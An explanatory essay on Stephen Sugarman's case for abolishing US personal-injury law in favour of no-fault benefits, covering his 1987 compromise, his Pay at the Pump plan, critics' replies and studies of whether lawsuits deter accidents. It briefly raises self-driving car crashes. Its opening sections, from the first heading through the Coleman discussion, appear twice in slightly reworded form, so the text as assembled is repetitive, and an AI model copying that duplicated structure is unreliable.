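# Stephen Sugarman's case for replacing tort law, and no-fault compensation for harms from AI

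## What did Sugarman want to abolish, and what would replace it?

Stephen Sugarman, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that the United States should stop compensating injured people through lawsuits. He made the case in an article, "Doing Away with Tort Law" (1985), and a book, *Doing Away with Personal Injury Law* (1989). He wanted to replace lawsuits with sick pay, disability benefits and health insurance for people who are hurt or ill, whatever the cause, and to have government regulators oversee safety. The same choice between lawsuits and a benefit scheme has come up again for injuries involving artificial intelligence, such as self-driving car crashes.

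### The law he was attacking

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury and recover money, called damages. Damages cover medical bills, lost wages, and non-financial harm, known as "pain and suffering". If the defendant behaved outrageously, a jury may add punitive damages.

In most accident cases, the injured person has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A few activities carry strict liability instead, so the defendant has to pay even after taking every care. *A Century of Change in Personal Injury Law* (Sugarman, 2000), a later history of the field, found that strict liability was largely confined to products with manufacturing defects and unusual hazards such as blasting with dynamite. Many scholars had wanted more strict liability. Their theory, called enterprise liability,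 was that a business that profits from an activity should pay for the resulting accidents. They argued that having to pay would make the business more careful, and that it could spread the loss across all its customers. Courts used these arguments mainly to expand negligence law.

Drivers, doctors and companies buy liability insurance, so their insurers usually pay the people they carelessly injure. No-fault schemes pay injured people without requiring proof that anyone was careless. Under workers' compensation, the main American example, an employee hurt at work receives set benefits and in return generally gives up the right to sue the employer. Social insurance also ignores the cause of the harm, so a person who cannot work receives disability pay regardless of why they cannot work. Abolition already had a precedent in New Zealand, which had replaced most injury lawsuits with a public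 accident scheme in the 1970s.

Sugarman was writing during a panic about liability insurance. In *Defining the Agenda for Serious Tort Reform* (1987), Cortese and Riemer cite a Justice Department survey in which premiums rose by as much as 400% for some towns and cities, 200% to 300% for architects and engineers, and 40% to 300% for manufacturers. In *Taking Advantage of the Torts Crisis* (1987), Sugarman reported that 40% of day care providers in one survey had lost their cover and that more than 12% of obstetricians had stopped delivering babies. He also noted that two large companies, the asbestos producer Johns-Manville and the contraceptive maker A.H. Robins, had sought bankruptcy protection from the claims against them. Asbestos was especially hard to insure because the illness may appear 20 to 30 years after exposure, as Trebilcock pointed out in *The Social Insurance-Deterrence Dilemma*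 (1987).

People at the time disagreed about how bad the crisis was. Snyder (1987), in *Serious Tort Reform Isn't*, cited a survey of risk managers at 232 large corporations. The survey's researchers concluded that the liability and insurance troubles had left only "a relatively minor dent" on big business. Sugarman admitted that some of the famous horror stories were distorted. President Reagan liked to mention a man who sued the phone company after a car hit him in a phone booth. Reagan left out the man's allegations that the booth stood 15 feet from a busy road, that a car had struck it before, and that its door had jammed when he tried to get out.

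State legislatures responded mostly by limiting what victims could collect. Florida capped damages for non-financial harm at $450,000 and New Hampshire at $875,000, while the Reagan administration wanted to cap pain-and-suffering and punitive damages at a combined $100,000. Sugarman had no objection to limits as such, but it bothered him that victims got almost nothing in exchange.

### Who gets paid, and how much

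Many people who need money after an injury have nobody to sue, such as a driver who hits a tree or a homeowner who falls off the roof while cleaning the gutters. Others have a good claim but never bring it. The Cato Institute's *Reforming Medical Malpractice Insurance* (1991) estimated that only about 10% of negligent medical injuries lead to a claim.

Sugarman thought the results for people who do sue looked like a lottery. In one of his examples, a federal judge in Texas tried several asbestos cases at once before separate juries, which heard the same evidence and returned very different verdicts. His source, however, is a newspaper advertisement placed by Johns-Manville, the main defendant in the asbestos litigation.

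Snyder, who directed the West Coast office of Consumers Union, answered the lottery charge with studies from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Median jury awards in big cities were close to those in small cities and rural counties. Judges, appeals and later bargaining also reduced extreme awards. About 20% of verdicts were reduced after trial, and winning plaintiffs received on average 71% of what the jury had awarded. These figures are evidence against the idea that juries are out of control. They do much less to answer Sugarman's actual complaint, which was that people with the same injury get different amounts, because individual awards can still vary when the median is stable.

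In *Tort as a Litigation Lottery*, Lytton, Rabin and Schuck (2011) make the better objection that every compensation system is somewhat arbitrary, so a reformer has to compare systems before picking one. Sugarman's own scheme, for example, would treat a person who recovers just before the six-month mark very differently from one who recovers just after it.

Sugarman also called the system intolerably wasteful, especially for small injuries, where lawyers and insurers on both sides work through a dispute over a modest sum. Some of the money pays for the same loss twice, because under the collateral source rule a court does not reduce damages by what the victim receives from insurance or benefits. A patient whose health plan has already paid the hospital can still recover the hospital bill from the defendant. Berkowitz, an economist at Rutgers, had no reason to think the indictment wrong, but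 asked "how does he know?" In *How Serious is Sugarman's "Serious Tort Law Reform"?* (1987), he noted that Sugarman wanted to judge tort law by comparing its costs with its benefits but never added up either.

### Is the justice real?

Sugarman gave a chapter of his book to answering the argument that, even if all these complaints are right, lawsuits do justice between two people and a benefits office cannot. According to Rabin (2021), in *Stephen Sugarman and the World of Responsibility for Injurious Conduct*, the chapter treats the justice goals of the academic literature as "illusionary" and argues from how the system works in practice. The clearest case is mass litigation, such as the thousands of asbestos claims that courts dealt with in batches. Sugarman thought the outcome could be less individual than a decision by the Social Security administration. Other critics, according to *In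 Defense of a Liberal Justice Theory of Torts*, argue that most defendants today are large organisations, and that even a defendant whom the court finds at fault often passes the loss to an insurer.

The best-known reply to Sugarman comes from the philosophy of corrective justice, the idea that a person who wrongs another must repair the harm. Coleman (2008), in *Doing away with Tort Law*, cites Sugarman's book as proof that serious theorists can imagine life without tort law, and then asks why nobody can as easily imagine life without contracts or criminal law. He blames an assumption he traces to Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which treated accidents as a social problem and tort law as a technology for reducing their cost. On that view, anyone with a better technology should replace tort law with it.

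Coleman wants to start from wrongs, by which he means breaches of a duty that one person owes to another. You can wrong someone without behaving badly. If you promise to meet a friend for lunch and stay away for an excellent reason, you have still wronged the friend. He then adds responsibility for outcomes, which he illustrates with two equally reckless drivers, Smith and Jones. Smith happens to drive down a street full of Olympic athletes, who all jump clear. Jones meets a group from an assisted-living home and injures them. Both are equally to blame for how they drove, but only Jones has injured people to whom he must answer, and he owes them repair. A disability cheque might cover the same bills, but nobody would have answered to the victims for what happened.

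Coleman explains well what a lawsuit means when it works as intended, but he says his argument doesn't imply that we should keep tort law, or that accident costs are the wrong basis for deciding. He only wants people to know what they would be giving up. Sugarman's complaint is that most injured people never had what Coleman describes. A patient may never learn, for example, that the surgeon was careless.

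If one accepts Coleman's premises, the insurance point seems weaker to me than its popularity suggests, because a man whose brother pays off his loan was still the one who owed it.

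## What did Sugarman want to abolish, and what would replace it?

Stephen Sugarman, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in the article "Doing Away with Tort Law" (1985) and the book *Doing Away with Personal Injury Law* (1989) that the United States should stop compensating injured people through lawsuits. He wanted people who are hurt or ill, whatever the cause, to receive sick pay, disability benefits and health insurance instead, and he wanted government regulators to look after safety. The same choice between lawsuits and a benefit scheme has come up again for injuries that involve artificial intelligence, such as crashes of self-driving cars.

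### The law he was attacking

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury and recover money, called damages. Damages cover medical bills, lost wages, and non-financial harm, known as "pain and suffering". If the defendant behaved outrageously, a jury may add punitive damages.

In most accident cases, the injured person has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A few activities carry strict liability instead, so the defendant has to pay however careful it was. In *A Century of Change in Personal Injury Law*, a later history of the field, Sugarman (2000) found that strict liability was largely confined to products with manufacturing defects and to unusual hazards such as blasting with dynamite. Many scholars had wanted to extend it. They argued for "enterprise liability", the idea that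 a business that profits from an activity should bear the cost of the resulting accidents. Having to pay would make the business more careful, and it could spread the loss across its customers. In practice, their arguments mostly helped to expand negligence law.

Careless people seldom pay out of pocket for the injuries they cause, because drivers, doctors and companies buy liability insurance, and their insurers pay the people they injure. Under workers' compensation, the main American example of no-fault compensation, an employee hurt at work receives set benefits without proving that anyone was careless, and in return generally gives up the right to sue the employer. Social insurance goes further and provides disability pay to people who cannot work, whatever the cause. New Zealand had already replaced most injury lawsuits with a public accident scheme in the 1970s.

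Sugarman was writing during a panic about liability insurance. Cortese and Riemer's *Defining the Agenda for Serious Tort Reform* (1987) cites a Justice Department survey in which some towns and cities faced premium rises of as much as 400%, architects and engineers paid 200% to 300% more, and manufacturers paid 40% to 300% more. Sugarman's *Taking Advantage of the Torts Crisis* (1987) reports that 40% of day care providers in one survey had lost their insurance, and that more than 12% of obstetricians had stopped delivering babies. It also notes that two large companies, the asbestos producer Johns-Manville and the contraceptive maker A.H. Robins, had filed for bankruptcy because of the claims against them. Asbestos was especially hard to insure because, as Trebilcock noted in *The Social Insurance-Deterrence Dilemma* (1987), the illness may appear 20 to 30 years after exposure.

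People at the time disagreed about how bad the crisis was. Snyder (1987), in *Serious Tort Reform Isn't*, cited a survey of risk managers at 232 large corporations. The researchers concluded that the liability and insurance troubles had left only "a relatively minor dent" on big business. Sugarman admitted that some of the famous horror stories were distorted. President Reagan told one about a man who sued the phone company after a car hit him in a phone booth. Reagan left out the man's allegations that the booth stood 15 feet from a busy road, that a car had struck it before, and that its door had jammed when he tried to get out.

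State legislatures responded mostly by limiting what victims could collect. Florida capped damages for non-financial harm at $450,000, and New Hampshire capped them at $875,000. The Reagan administration wanted a $100,000 cap on pain and suffering and punitive damages combined. Sugarman did not object to limits as such, but it bothered him that victims got almost nothing in exchange.

### Who gets paid, and how much

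Many people who need money after an injury have nobody to sue, such as a driver who hits a tree or a homeowner who falls off the roof. Others have a good claim but never bring it. The Cato Institute's *Reforming Medical Malpractice Insurance* (1991) estimated that only about 10% of negligent medical injuries lead to a claim.

Sugarman thought the results for people who do sue looked like a lottery. In his most vivid example, a federal judge in Texas tried several asbestos cases at once before separate juries, which heard the same evidence and returned very different verdicts. His source, however, was a newspaper advertisement placed by Johns-Manville, the major defendant in the asbestos litigation.

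Snyder, who directed the West Coast office of Consumers Union, answered the lottery charge with studies from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Median jury awards in big cities were close to those in small cities and rural counties. Judges, appeals and later bargaining also trimmed extreme awards. They reduced about 20% of verdicts after trial, and winning plaintiffs received on average 71% of what the jury had awarded. These figures are evidence against the claim that juries are out of control, but they do much less to answer the complaint that people with the same injury get different amounts, because individual awards can vary widely around a stable median.

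Lytton, Rabin and Schuck (2011), in *Tort as a Litigation Lottery*, make the better objection that every compensation system is somewhat arbitrary, so a reformer has to compare systems before picking one. Sugarman's own compromise, for example, would treat a person who recovers just before a six-month mark very differently from one who recovers just after.

He also called the system intolerably wasteful, especially for small injuries, where lawyers and insurers on both sides work through a dispute over a modest sum. Some of the money also pays for the same loss twice, because under the collateral source rule a court does not reduce damages by what the victim receives from insurance or benefits. A patient whose health plan has already paid the hospital, for example, can still recover the hospital bill from the defendant. Berkowitz, an economist at Rutgers, asked "how does he know?" in *How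 Serious is Sugarman's "Serious Tort Law Reform"?* (1987). He had no reason to think Sugarman's criticisms were wrong, but observed that Sugarman wanted to judge tort law by comparing its costs with its benefits and never properly added up either.

### Is the justice real?

Sugarman gave a chapter of his book to the argument that, even if all these complaints are right, lawsuits do justice between two people in a way a benefits office cannot. In *Stephen Sugarman and the World of Responsibility for Injurious Conduct*, Rabin (2021) says the chapter treats the justice goals of the academic literature as "illusionary" and argues from how the system works in practice. Mass litigation is the clearest example. Courts facing thousands of similar claims dealt with them in batches, and Sugarman thought this could give claimants less individual treatment than they would get with a Social Security claim.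 *In Defense of a Liberal Justice Theory of Torts* reports other critics' objection that most defendants today are large organisations, and that even a defendant at fault often passes the loss to an insurer.

Coleman (2008) replies to Sugarman from the philosophy of corrective justice, the idea that a person who wrongs another must repair the harm. *Doing away with Tort Law* cites Sugarman's book as proof that serious theorists can imagine life without tort law, then asks why nobody finds it equally easy to imagine life without contracts or criminal law. Coleman blames an assumption he traces to Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which treated accidents as a social problem and tort law as a technology for reducing their cost. On that view, a better technology should replace tort law.

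Coleman wants to start from wrongs, by which he means breaches of a duty that one person owes to another. Someone can commit a wrong without behaving badly. A man who promises to meet a friend for lunch and stays away for an excellent reason has still wronged the friend. Coleman then adds responsibility for outcomes, which he illustrates with two equally reckless drivers, Smith and Jones. Smith happens to drive down a street full of Olympic athletes, who all get out of the way. Jones meets a group from an assisted-living community and injures them. The two men are equally to blame for how they drove, but only Jones has victims he must answer to, and he owes them repair. A disability cheque might cover the same bills, but nobody would then have answered to the victims for what happened.

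This is a good account of what a lawsuit means when it works as intended, but it makes a more modest case for keeping tort law than it first appears to. Coleman admits that his argument doesn't rule out abolishing tort law, or deciding the matter by looking at accident costs. He only wants people to know what they would be giving up. Sugarman can answer that many injured people never had it. A patient who never learns that the surgeon was careless, for example, gets none of what Coleman describes. But the complaint about insurers is weaker than its popularity suggests, because someone can owe money even if another person pays it, as when a man's brother pays off his loan.

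In his 1987 compromise proposal, Sugarman kept punitive damages because victims of deliberate injury may feel legitimate outrage that a benefit payment does nothing to relieve.

### The full plan and the compromise

The 1989 book proposed replacing tort law entirely. As Rabin summarises it, employees disabled for six months or less would receive income and health benefits through their jobs, whatever the cause. An expanded Social Security system would support people with longer disabilities and most disabled people without jobs. Compensation for pain and suffering would mostly disappear, though Sugarman hesitated over the worst injuries and allowed that the state might pay fixed sums for them from a set schedule. Regulators would be responsible for preventing accidents, since he held that lawsuits add little to the safety that regulation, markets and ordinary prudence already provide.

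Sugarman knew that no legislature was about to pass this, so in 1987 he offered a compromise, which he repeated in outline in the book. It treats injured people differently depending on how badly they are hurt. Those who return to normal life within six months and have no serious permanent impairment or disfigurement could not sue for lost earnings or for pain and suffering, and could sue for medical costs only in the rare case where nothing else covered them. In return, almost every employee would get sick leave for the first week and then disability insurance worth about 85% of after-tax pay, on earnings up to twice the state average wage, for up to six months.

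Sugarman expected this to remove 80 to 90% of injury claims from the courts. He based the estimate on Michigan, where a similar threshold for car accidents had excluded 89% of potential claimants, and lowered it somewhat because other kinds of accident produce fewer minor injuries.

People with serious injuries would keep the right to sue, under new rules:

- The defendant pays the successful claimant's legal fees on top of the damages. On the sliding scale that California used for medical cases, the fee on a $300,000 award would be $71,500.
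- The victim's own carelessness no longer reduces the award.
- The collateral source rule goes into reverse for basic social insurance and employee benefits, so defendants stop paying for losses that those benefits already cover.
- Pain and suffering awards stop at $150,000, a sum that Sugarman thought a victim could easily invest to yield $1,000 a month for life (which takes a return of 8% a year).
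- The judge, and no longer the jury, decides on punitive damages.

Suppose a worker takes home $1,000 a week, earns less than the ceiling, and cannot work for ten weeks. The short-term half would replace 85% of her take-home pay, giving her $850 a week, or $8,500 in all. (If her sick leave paid the first week in full, she would get $8,650.) She would get the same amount whether a car hit her, a machine broke her wrist or she had pneumonia. Her health plan would pay the doctors, and the income would arrive while she was off work.

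Suppose she has to rely on a lawsuit instead. If she has pneumonia, she will usually get nothing. If a machine injured her, she would probably claim workers' compensation, and might also sue the manufacturer if the machine was defective. She has the best chance if she was hit by a car. Say the driver was careless and his insurer settles for $20,000, half for lost pay and half for pain and suffering. A lawyer who charges 40% takes $8,000 and leaves her $12,000, minus expenses. That is more than the $8,500 benefit, and if her job provides sick pay she may be able to keep that as well. But she has to prove the driver was careless, and she waits for the money until the case ends. On these invented numbers, her chance of winning would have to be above 71% for the lawsuit to be worth more to her on average than the benefit.

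### The critics of 1987

The San Diego Law Review devoted much of its *Tort Reform Symposium* (1987) to this compromise. Sugarman wrote the lead article, *Serious Tort Law Reform*, and others replied. Gray, in *On Sugarman on Tort-Chopping*, agreed with the overall proposal but preferred to build on changes already under way in tort law. Little, in *Up with Torts*, wanted to reform tort law from within. Cortese and Riemer reported that Lawyers for Civil Justice, a defence-side group, supported several of the changes, including reform of the collateral source rule. Sugarman had some reason to worry about this support, because a legislature could easily pass the parts of his package that cut damages without the benefits.

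Berkowitz doubted the remedy. He described a high school graduate who is hurt in a car crash on prom night and was due to start work on Monday. The plan would not replace any lost earnings because the graduate has none yet. People between jobs would have a similar problem. The self-employed would apparently have no duty to insure themselves for sick leave, and firms with fewer than five employees would not have to provide it.

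He also thought the plan would cripple workers' compensation. Sugarman wanted to limit that system, like the courts, to longer disabilities, but only about a tenth of temporary total disability cases last more than 26 weeks. Employers would have little reason to report an accident promptly if no claim could follow for half a year, and by then it would be hard to tell whether the injury had happened at work. This serious administrative objection applies more to the compromise than to the full plan, under which nobody would have to establish the cause of a disability because it would never matter.

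Snyder argued that people without wages would lose out. A housewife who wins a lawsuit can recover the cost of hiring someone to clean and look after the children, but under Sugarman's plan she would get nothing for this after a short-term injury. Snyder also predicted more accidents, because companies would face fewer and smaller claims, and Berkowitz agreed that the plan would weaken incentives for safety. The plan in the 1989 book partly addressed the concern about coverage, since expanded Social Security would cover most disabled people without jobs, but it did not reduce the concern about safety.

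Sugarman expected the savings from tort law to pay for the new benefits, and Snyder's evidence against this is mixed. Snyder pointed out that the insurer Aetna had raised its premiums by 17.2% after Florida passed similar limits, and cited a survey of about 1,200 insurance adjusters who saw little effect from most recent reforms. But Snyder conceded in a footnote that those adjusters did expect lower payouts from a nationwide cap on damages for pain and suffering combined with a mandatory deduction for other benefits, which are two of Sugarman's main proposals. Snyder also warned that limits on lawyers' fees would drive good lawyers away from injury work, which may be right, but gave no weight to the fact that victims would no longer pay the fees.

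### Pay at the Pump

Sugarman's next plan, published in 1993 as *"Pay at the Pump" Auto Insurance*, dealt only with car crashes. By then, about half the states had some form of no-fault insurance for them. These laws followed a 1965 proposal by Robert Keeton and Jeffrey O'Connell, under which a driver's own insurer would pay medical costs and 85% of lost wages, up to $10,000 in total. Injured people could still sue for losses above set amounts.

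Sugarman wanted to end almost all of these lawsuits, including those over the most serious injuries. In Rabin's account of the plan, victims could sue only drivers guilty of egregious misconduct, and injured drivers would lose their no-fault benefits only if they were guilty of it themselves. A fuel tax would provide most of the money, so that people who drive more pay more, and charges based on the safety records of drivers and vehicles would provide the rest.

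Those charges depart from Sugarman's earlier proposal to leave safety to regulators. Berkowitz had complained in 1987 that pooling the cost of accidents hides it from the people who cause them, and the charges put some of that cost back on risky drivers without lawsuits. But Sugarman did this through a fund for one kind of accident, and he had criticised such schemes for leaving out people whose needs were the same but had a different cause.

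## Why did he think lawsuits prevent few accidents, and does the evidence agree?

Sugarman thought lawsuits did almost nothing for safety, while most economists who wrote about tort law thought the opposite. In their models, a company that has to pay for the injuries it carelessly causes will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. The evidence suggests that Sugarman overstated his case, most clearly about drivers, but it doesn't support the economists' models any better.

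### The case against deterrence

Half of Sugarman's argument is that people already have good reasons to be careful. His 1989 book, in a passage quoted in *Stephen Sugarman and the World of Responsibility for Injurious Conduct*, lists self-preservation, markets, personal morality and government regulation. A driver who speeds could kill himself, and a manufacturer whose products hurt people will lose customers. Most people don't want to injure anyone, and traffic police and safety inspectors deal with some of those who don't care. If these reasons are enough, people don't need the threat of a lawsuit to make them careful.

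The other half of his argument is that, where it isn't enough, the threat of a lawsuit often fails too. People may not know what the law requires, or may ignore a small chance of paying damages years later. Some are too incompetent to take proper care, whatever the threat. Schwartz (1994), in *Reality in the Economic Analysis of Tort Law*, collected the objections of Sugarman and nine like-minded scholars. Many of them also argued that much carelessness is a momentary lapse that nobody chooses, and that a liability insurer often pays when it injures someone.

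Sugarman also argued in 1987 that fear of lawsuits made people behave badly, and that tort law produced more of this perverse behaviour than safety. His main examples were doctors. According to reports he cited, many ordered needless tests, some did not recommend the treatment they privately thought best, and growing numbers subscribed to lists of patients who had sued other doctors. Trebilcock described a similar problem with hazardous waste. When insurance became scarce, some disposal sites passed to small firms with little capital, which were willing to go bankrupt if anyone sued.

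Suppose a company can spend $4,000 on a safety guard that cuts the chance of a machine causing a $1 million injury from 2% to 1%. The guard prevents $10,000 of expected harm, so it is well worth buying. But if only one victim in five makes a claim, and those who do recover half their loss, the guard reduces the company's expected liability by only $1,000, from $2,000 to $1,000. If an insurer pays the claims and charges the same premium with or without the guard, the guard saves the company nothing.

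If an injury would also drive away customers and cost the company $500,000 in sales, the guard prevents $5,000 in expected lost sales as well. The company will then buy the guard whether or not anyone can sue.

One claim in five is not especially pessimistic, given how few victims of medical negligence make a claim. But there is also a gap in Sugarman's argument. If the guard cost $5,500, the fear of losing customers would not quite justify it, but the extra $1,000 saved on claims would make it worth buying. An uninsured company would also still refuse an $8,000 guard, even though it would prevent $10,000 of harm.

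### Schwartz's reply

Schwartz answers Sugarman by separating two claims that both sides had treated as one. The strong claim is that tort law deters carelessness as thoroughly as the economic models predict. The moderate claim is that it deters a meaningful amount of carelessness, but much less than the models predict. In the example, the strong claim holds only if the company buys every guard that costs less than $10,000, while the moderate claim holds if some companies buy the $5,500 guard.

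Sugarman thought the critics had defeated the strong claim about deterrence. The models implied that nobody would ever be negligent, yet many drivers, doctors and manufacturers still were. Landes and Posner, two of the leading economists in the field, asked in their book, "Why are there any negligence cases?" and spent a page and a half on the question.

But each objection applies to some kinds of accident and not to others. Self-preservation restrains a pilot, who may be the first to die in a crash, but not a surgeon. Conscience is strong among doctors but uneven among motorists. A homeowner may leave a roller skate in the hall through a lapse, but never fencing the swimming pool is a decision. Most doctors had liability insurance with premiums that didn't depend on their own record, while Ford and the City of Los Angeles paid claims themselves.

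This is why Schwartz says that Sugarman overreached. Sugarman had concluded that tort law was "unlikely" to deter anything, when his objections showed only that it deters imperfectly. (In his 1987 compromise proposal he said even less on the subject. Snyder complained that he confined it to a footnote about "a lack of evidence".)

Schwartz is right about the logic, but the moderate claim is only a weak defence of tort law. Sugarman also complained that the system is extremely expensive, and a small amount of deterrence might not be worth the cost. Schwartz saw this, and came to tentatively favourable conclusions about lawsuits over car accidents and medical malpractice. Whether those lawsuits are worth their cost depends on how many injuries they prevent, which researchers still disagree about. Van Rooij and Brownlee (2021), in *Does Tort Deter?*, called the evidence "inconclusive".

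### Drivers

Road accidents are the best test, because some governments restricted lawsuits over them and others did not. The American no-fault laws of the 1970s blocked only the less serious claims. Quebec ended injury lawsuits over car accidents altogether, and Australia's Northern Territory approved a similar plan in 1979. New Zealand abolished lawsuits for accidents of every kind in 1974.

Such laws might make people drive worse because careless drivers no longer have to compensate the people they injure, and they receive compensation themselves even if the crash was entirely their fault.

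Schwartz reviewed studies of the American states by Elizabeth Landes, by Zador and Lund, and by Sloan and colleagues, as well as work by Gaudry and Devlin on Quebec and by McEwin and Swan on New Zealand and the Northern Territory. Cohen and Dehejia later analyzed data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1970 to 1998 in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities* (2003).

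| Study | Change in the law | Estimated effect on road deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Landes | Strong no-fault laws, US states | More than 10% higher |
| Zador and Lund | No-fault laws, US states | No increase |
| Sloan and colleagues | Laws barring a quarter of claims, US states | 18% higher |
| Cohen and Dehejia | No-fault laws, US states | About 6% higher |
| Gaudry | End of injury lawsuits, Quebec | 7% higher |
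| Devlin | End of injury lawsuits, Quebec | About 10% higher |
| McEwin | End of injury lawsuits, New Zealand and Northern Territory | 16% higher |
| Swan | End of injury lawsuits, New Zealand and Northern Territory | 20% higher |

The American results are the most disputed. Other researchers seriously criticised Landes's methods, and four studies published between 1985 and 1992 found no increase in accidents or deaths. Schwartz thought Zador and Lund's was the most impressive. Cohen and Dehejia used instrumental variables, a statistical method meant to separate the effect of a law from the circumstances that led a state to pass it. Even their estimate isn't entirely settled, because NBER's summary of the research, *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, gives about 10%.

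Cohen and Dehejia also found that more car insurance leads to more deaths. *On the Road Again*, which followed American states from 1982 to 2006, found higher death rates where the law required drivers to buy more cover. These findings seem to support Sugarman's view that insurance weakens the threat of a lawsuit. But they fit poorly with his larger claim that lawsuits prevent few accidents. If drivers never worried about liability, insuring them against it should not have made them less careful.

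### Lawsuits or premiums?

Most drivers feel the threat of liability through the price of their insurance. Insurers charge drivers more if they have caused crashes (experience rating) or belong to a group with a high accident rate, such as teenagers. A 1972 study by Grayston found that higher liability premiums reduced the number of drivers and therefore the number of injuries. Accidents were also less common in states that gave insurers more freedom to set prices by group and driving record.

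Schwartz thought California's experience in the 1980s fitted this pattern. In 1980, teenagers were 7% of the state's drivers and were in nearly 17% of injury accidents. By 1990, they were 5% of drivers and were in 12% of these accidents. Expensive insurance had kept many of them off the road, though other causes contributed.

When Quebec ended lawsuits, it also changed its insurance prices, dropping the higher rates for teenage drivers. Gaudry blamed the extra deaths mainly on such pricing changes, which he considered logically separate from no-fault compensation. Devlin blamed the deaths partly on the end of experience rating and partly on the guarantee of compensation to careless drivers. But she thought flat premiums followed naturally from the idea of no-fault.

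Gaudry's argument on this last point is stronger. A no-fault scheme can charge dangerous drivers more, and Sugarman's own fuel-tax plan would have done so. Quebec's figures therefore probably overstate the danger of ending lawsuits while keeping premiums that reflect risk, though they are reasonable evidence that ending both is dangerous. Neither study can show how many of the deaths better pricing would have prevented, and if Devlin is right about guaranteed compensation, some would have happened anyway.

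Experiments on individuals have found little sign that the threat of a lawsuit changes what people do. In *Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?* (2012), Cardi, Penfield and Yoon asked more than 700 first-year law students how likely they would be to do various risky things under different legal rules. The prospect of criminal punishment changed their answers a lot, but the prospect of paying damages made no significant difference. The study measured only stated intentions, but law students should be unusually alert to the risk of being sued.

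*Incentivized Torts* (2021), by Dillbary, Metcalf and Stoddard, reports paid laboratory experiments with more than 200 people. Some rules that held a whole group liable encouraged participants to cause harm, and to do it in as large a group as possible. These results are compatible with the road studies, since an insurance premium is a certain yearly cost, while a lawsuit is an unlikely future event.

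### New Zealand

New Zealand's switch from lawsuits to a compensation scheme would be an ideal test of Sugarman's position if less had changed there at the same time. Brown found that road deaths fell after 1974. But by then the country had begun to require seat belts and motorcycle helmets, and the oil crises had sharply reduced driving, so Brown could not isolate the scheme's effect. McEwin's and Swan's estimates imply that deaths would have fallen further if people had still been able to sue.

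Outside road safety, Schwartz had to rely on impressions. Patricia Danzon, an economist who visited the country, reported that informed observers thought medical standards had become laxer. Richard Miller, a law professor from Hawaii, spent several months there and saw cranes lifting heavy loads over pedestrians and children climbing on the rubble of demolished buildings. But he admitted that he had not compared conditions before and after 1974 and that the old tort system had not deterred much either.

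Margaret Vennell, a New Zealand legal scholar who had helped administer the scheme and generally supported it, described doctors who experimented on patients without their consent. In one case, women with a precancerous cervical condition received what amounted to placebos for years. This appears to be the experiment at National Women's Hospital in Auckland that began in 1966, when New Zealanders could still sue.

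Her swimming pool example is more damaging to Sugarman's argument, because the kind of regulation he was counting on existed but did little. A statute required homeowners to fence their pools to protect local children, but the authorities barely enforced it and many owners ignored it.

### Employers

Moore and Viscusi compared workplace deaths in American states before and after those states raised workers' compensation benefits. They inferred from the change that workers' compensation reduces deaths by about 33%, compared with employers paying nothing for injuries. That figure is an extrapolation, because no state in their comparison had reduced employers' liability to zero.

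It is also evidence about a no-fault system. It suggests that employers take more care when injuries cost them money, but it doesn't show that the cost has to come from lawsuits. Chelius found that the original switch from negligence lawsuits to workers' compensation in the 1910s reduced deaths at work, while Fishback, who looked mainly at coal mining, found that it increased accidents.

Some evidence also suggests that lawsuits prevent accidents. In 1908 Congress made it easier for railroad workers to sue their employers, and in a later study Stole credited the law with saving as many as 32,000 lives over 72 years. Schwartz interviewed the risk managers of two large railroads, who persuaded him that the law still mattered. Once workers began to claim for hearing loss, for example, the railroads introduced measures to protect their hearing.

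The workers' compensation result is a bigger problem for Sugarman than it first appears, because a general benefit scheme that ignores the cause of an injury would not charge the employer for it unless a separate charge were added.

### Doctors and hospitals

A team at Harvard examined the records of 31,000 patients who were in New York hospitals in 1984. About 4% had been injured by their treatment, and negligence caused a quarter of those injuries. Malpractice claims were up to five times as common in some regions as in others, so the team could check whether hospitals that faced more claims were less negligent.

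In a 1991 book, Paul Weiler, a member of the team, described the effect as "fairly modest". Two years later, he and his co-authors used the same data to estimate what would happen without malpractice liability, and concluded that liability was preventing about 30% of negligent injuries. The two descriptions are compatible, but the 30% estimate depends on a trend continuing far beyond the range the team observed.

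The best single example in favour of lawsuits comes from anaesthesia. Doctors at Harvard's hospitals developed a strict system for monitoring patients, largely because accidents with anaesthetics had led to many claims. They introduced it in 1985, and accidents fell sharply. The national society of anaesthesiologists issued its own guidelines the next year, and these worked so well that many insurers cut their premiums.

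The evidence that a court ruling changed eye examinations is less convincing. In 1974 Washington's highest court held an eye doctor negligent for not testing a patient for glaucoma. Among 17 states that a researcher named Wiley compared, Washington rose from 13th to fifth in how routinely doctors tested patients under 40. But testing also increased in other states, and Wiley credited the ruling with only a small part of the change.

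Two newer studies had different results. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compared patients in the American military health system, where service members treated at military hospitals could not sue for malpractice but their families could. Hospital spending was about 5% lower for patients who could not sue, and the study found no measurable harm to their health. This is close to what Sugarman would have predicted, since the extra care given to patients who could sue seems to have been wasted.

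However, *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, by Zabinski and Black, found that hospitals in five states that capped malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005 gradually became less safe compared with those in other states. A reviewer who discussed their work in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, called the earlier evidence on tort deterrence "maddeningly inconclusive".

The findings may differ because the studies measure different things. Service members and their families share the same operating theatres, so comparing them can reveal a doctor's decision to order another scan but will largely miss precautions that protect everyone in the building, such as the anaesthesia reforms. If so, Sugarman had a good case about needless tests but a weaker one about hospital safety systems.

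### Companies

Most of the evidence about companies is self-reported. In the survey of corporate risk managers that Snyder used against Sugarman, about 32% said product liability had led them to make a design safer and about 37% said they had improved their labels, but these answers reflect well on the managers who gave them.

The summary of a 1983 RAND study of nine manufacturers called liability a powerful influence on product design, but when Schwartz read the full text, he found only one company that liability had significantly influenced towards safer designs. Graham studied the car industry and found that verdicts had led carmakers to make some safety improvements sooner. But when he analysed 38 years of road deaths, he could not show that product liability had been a major benefit.

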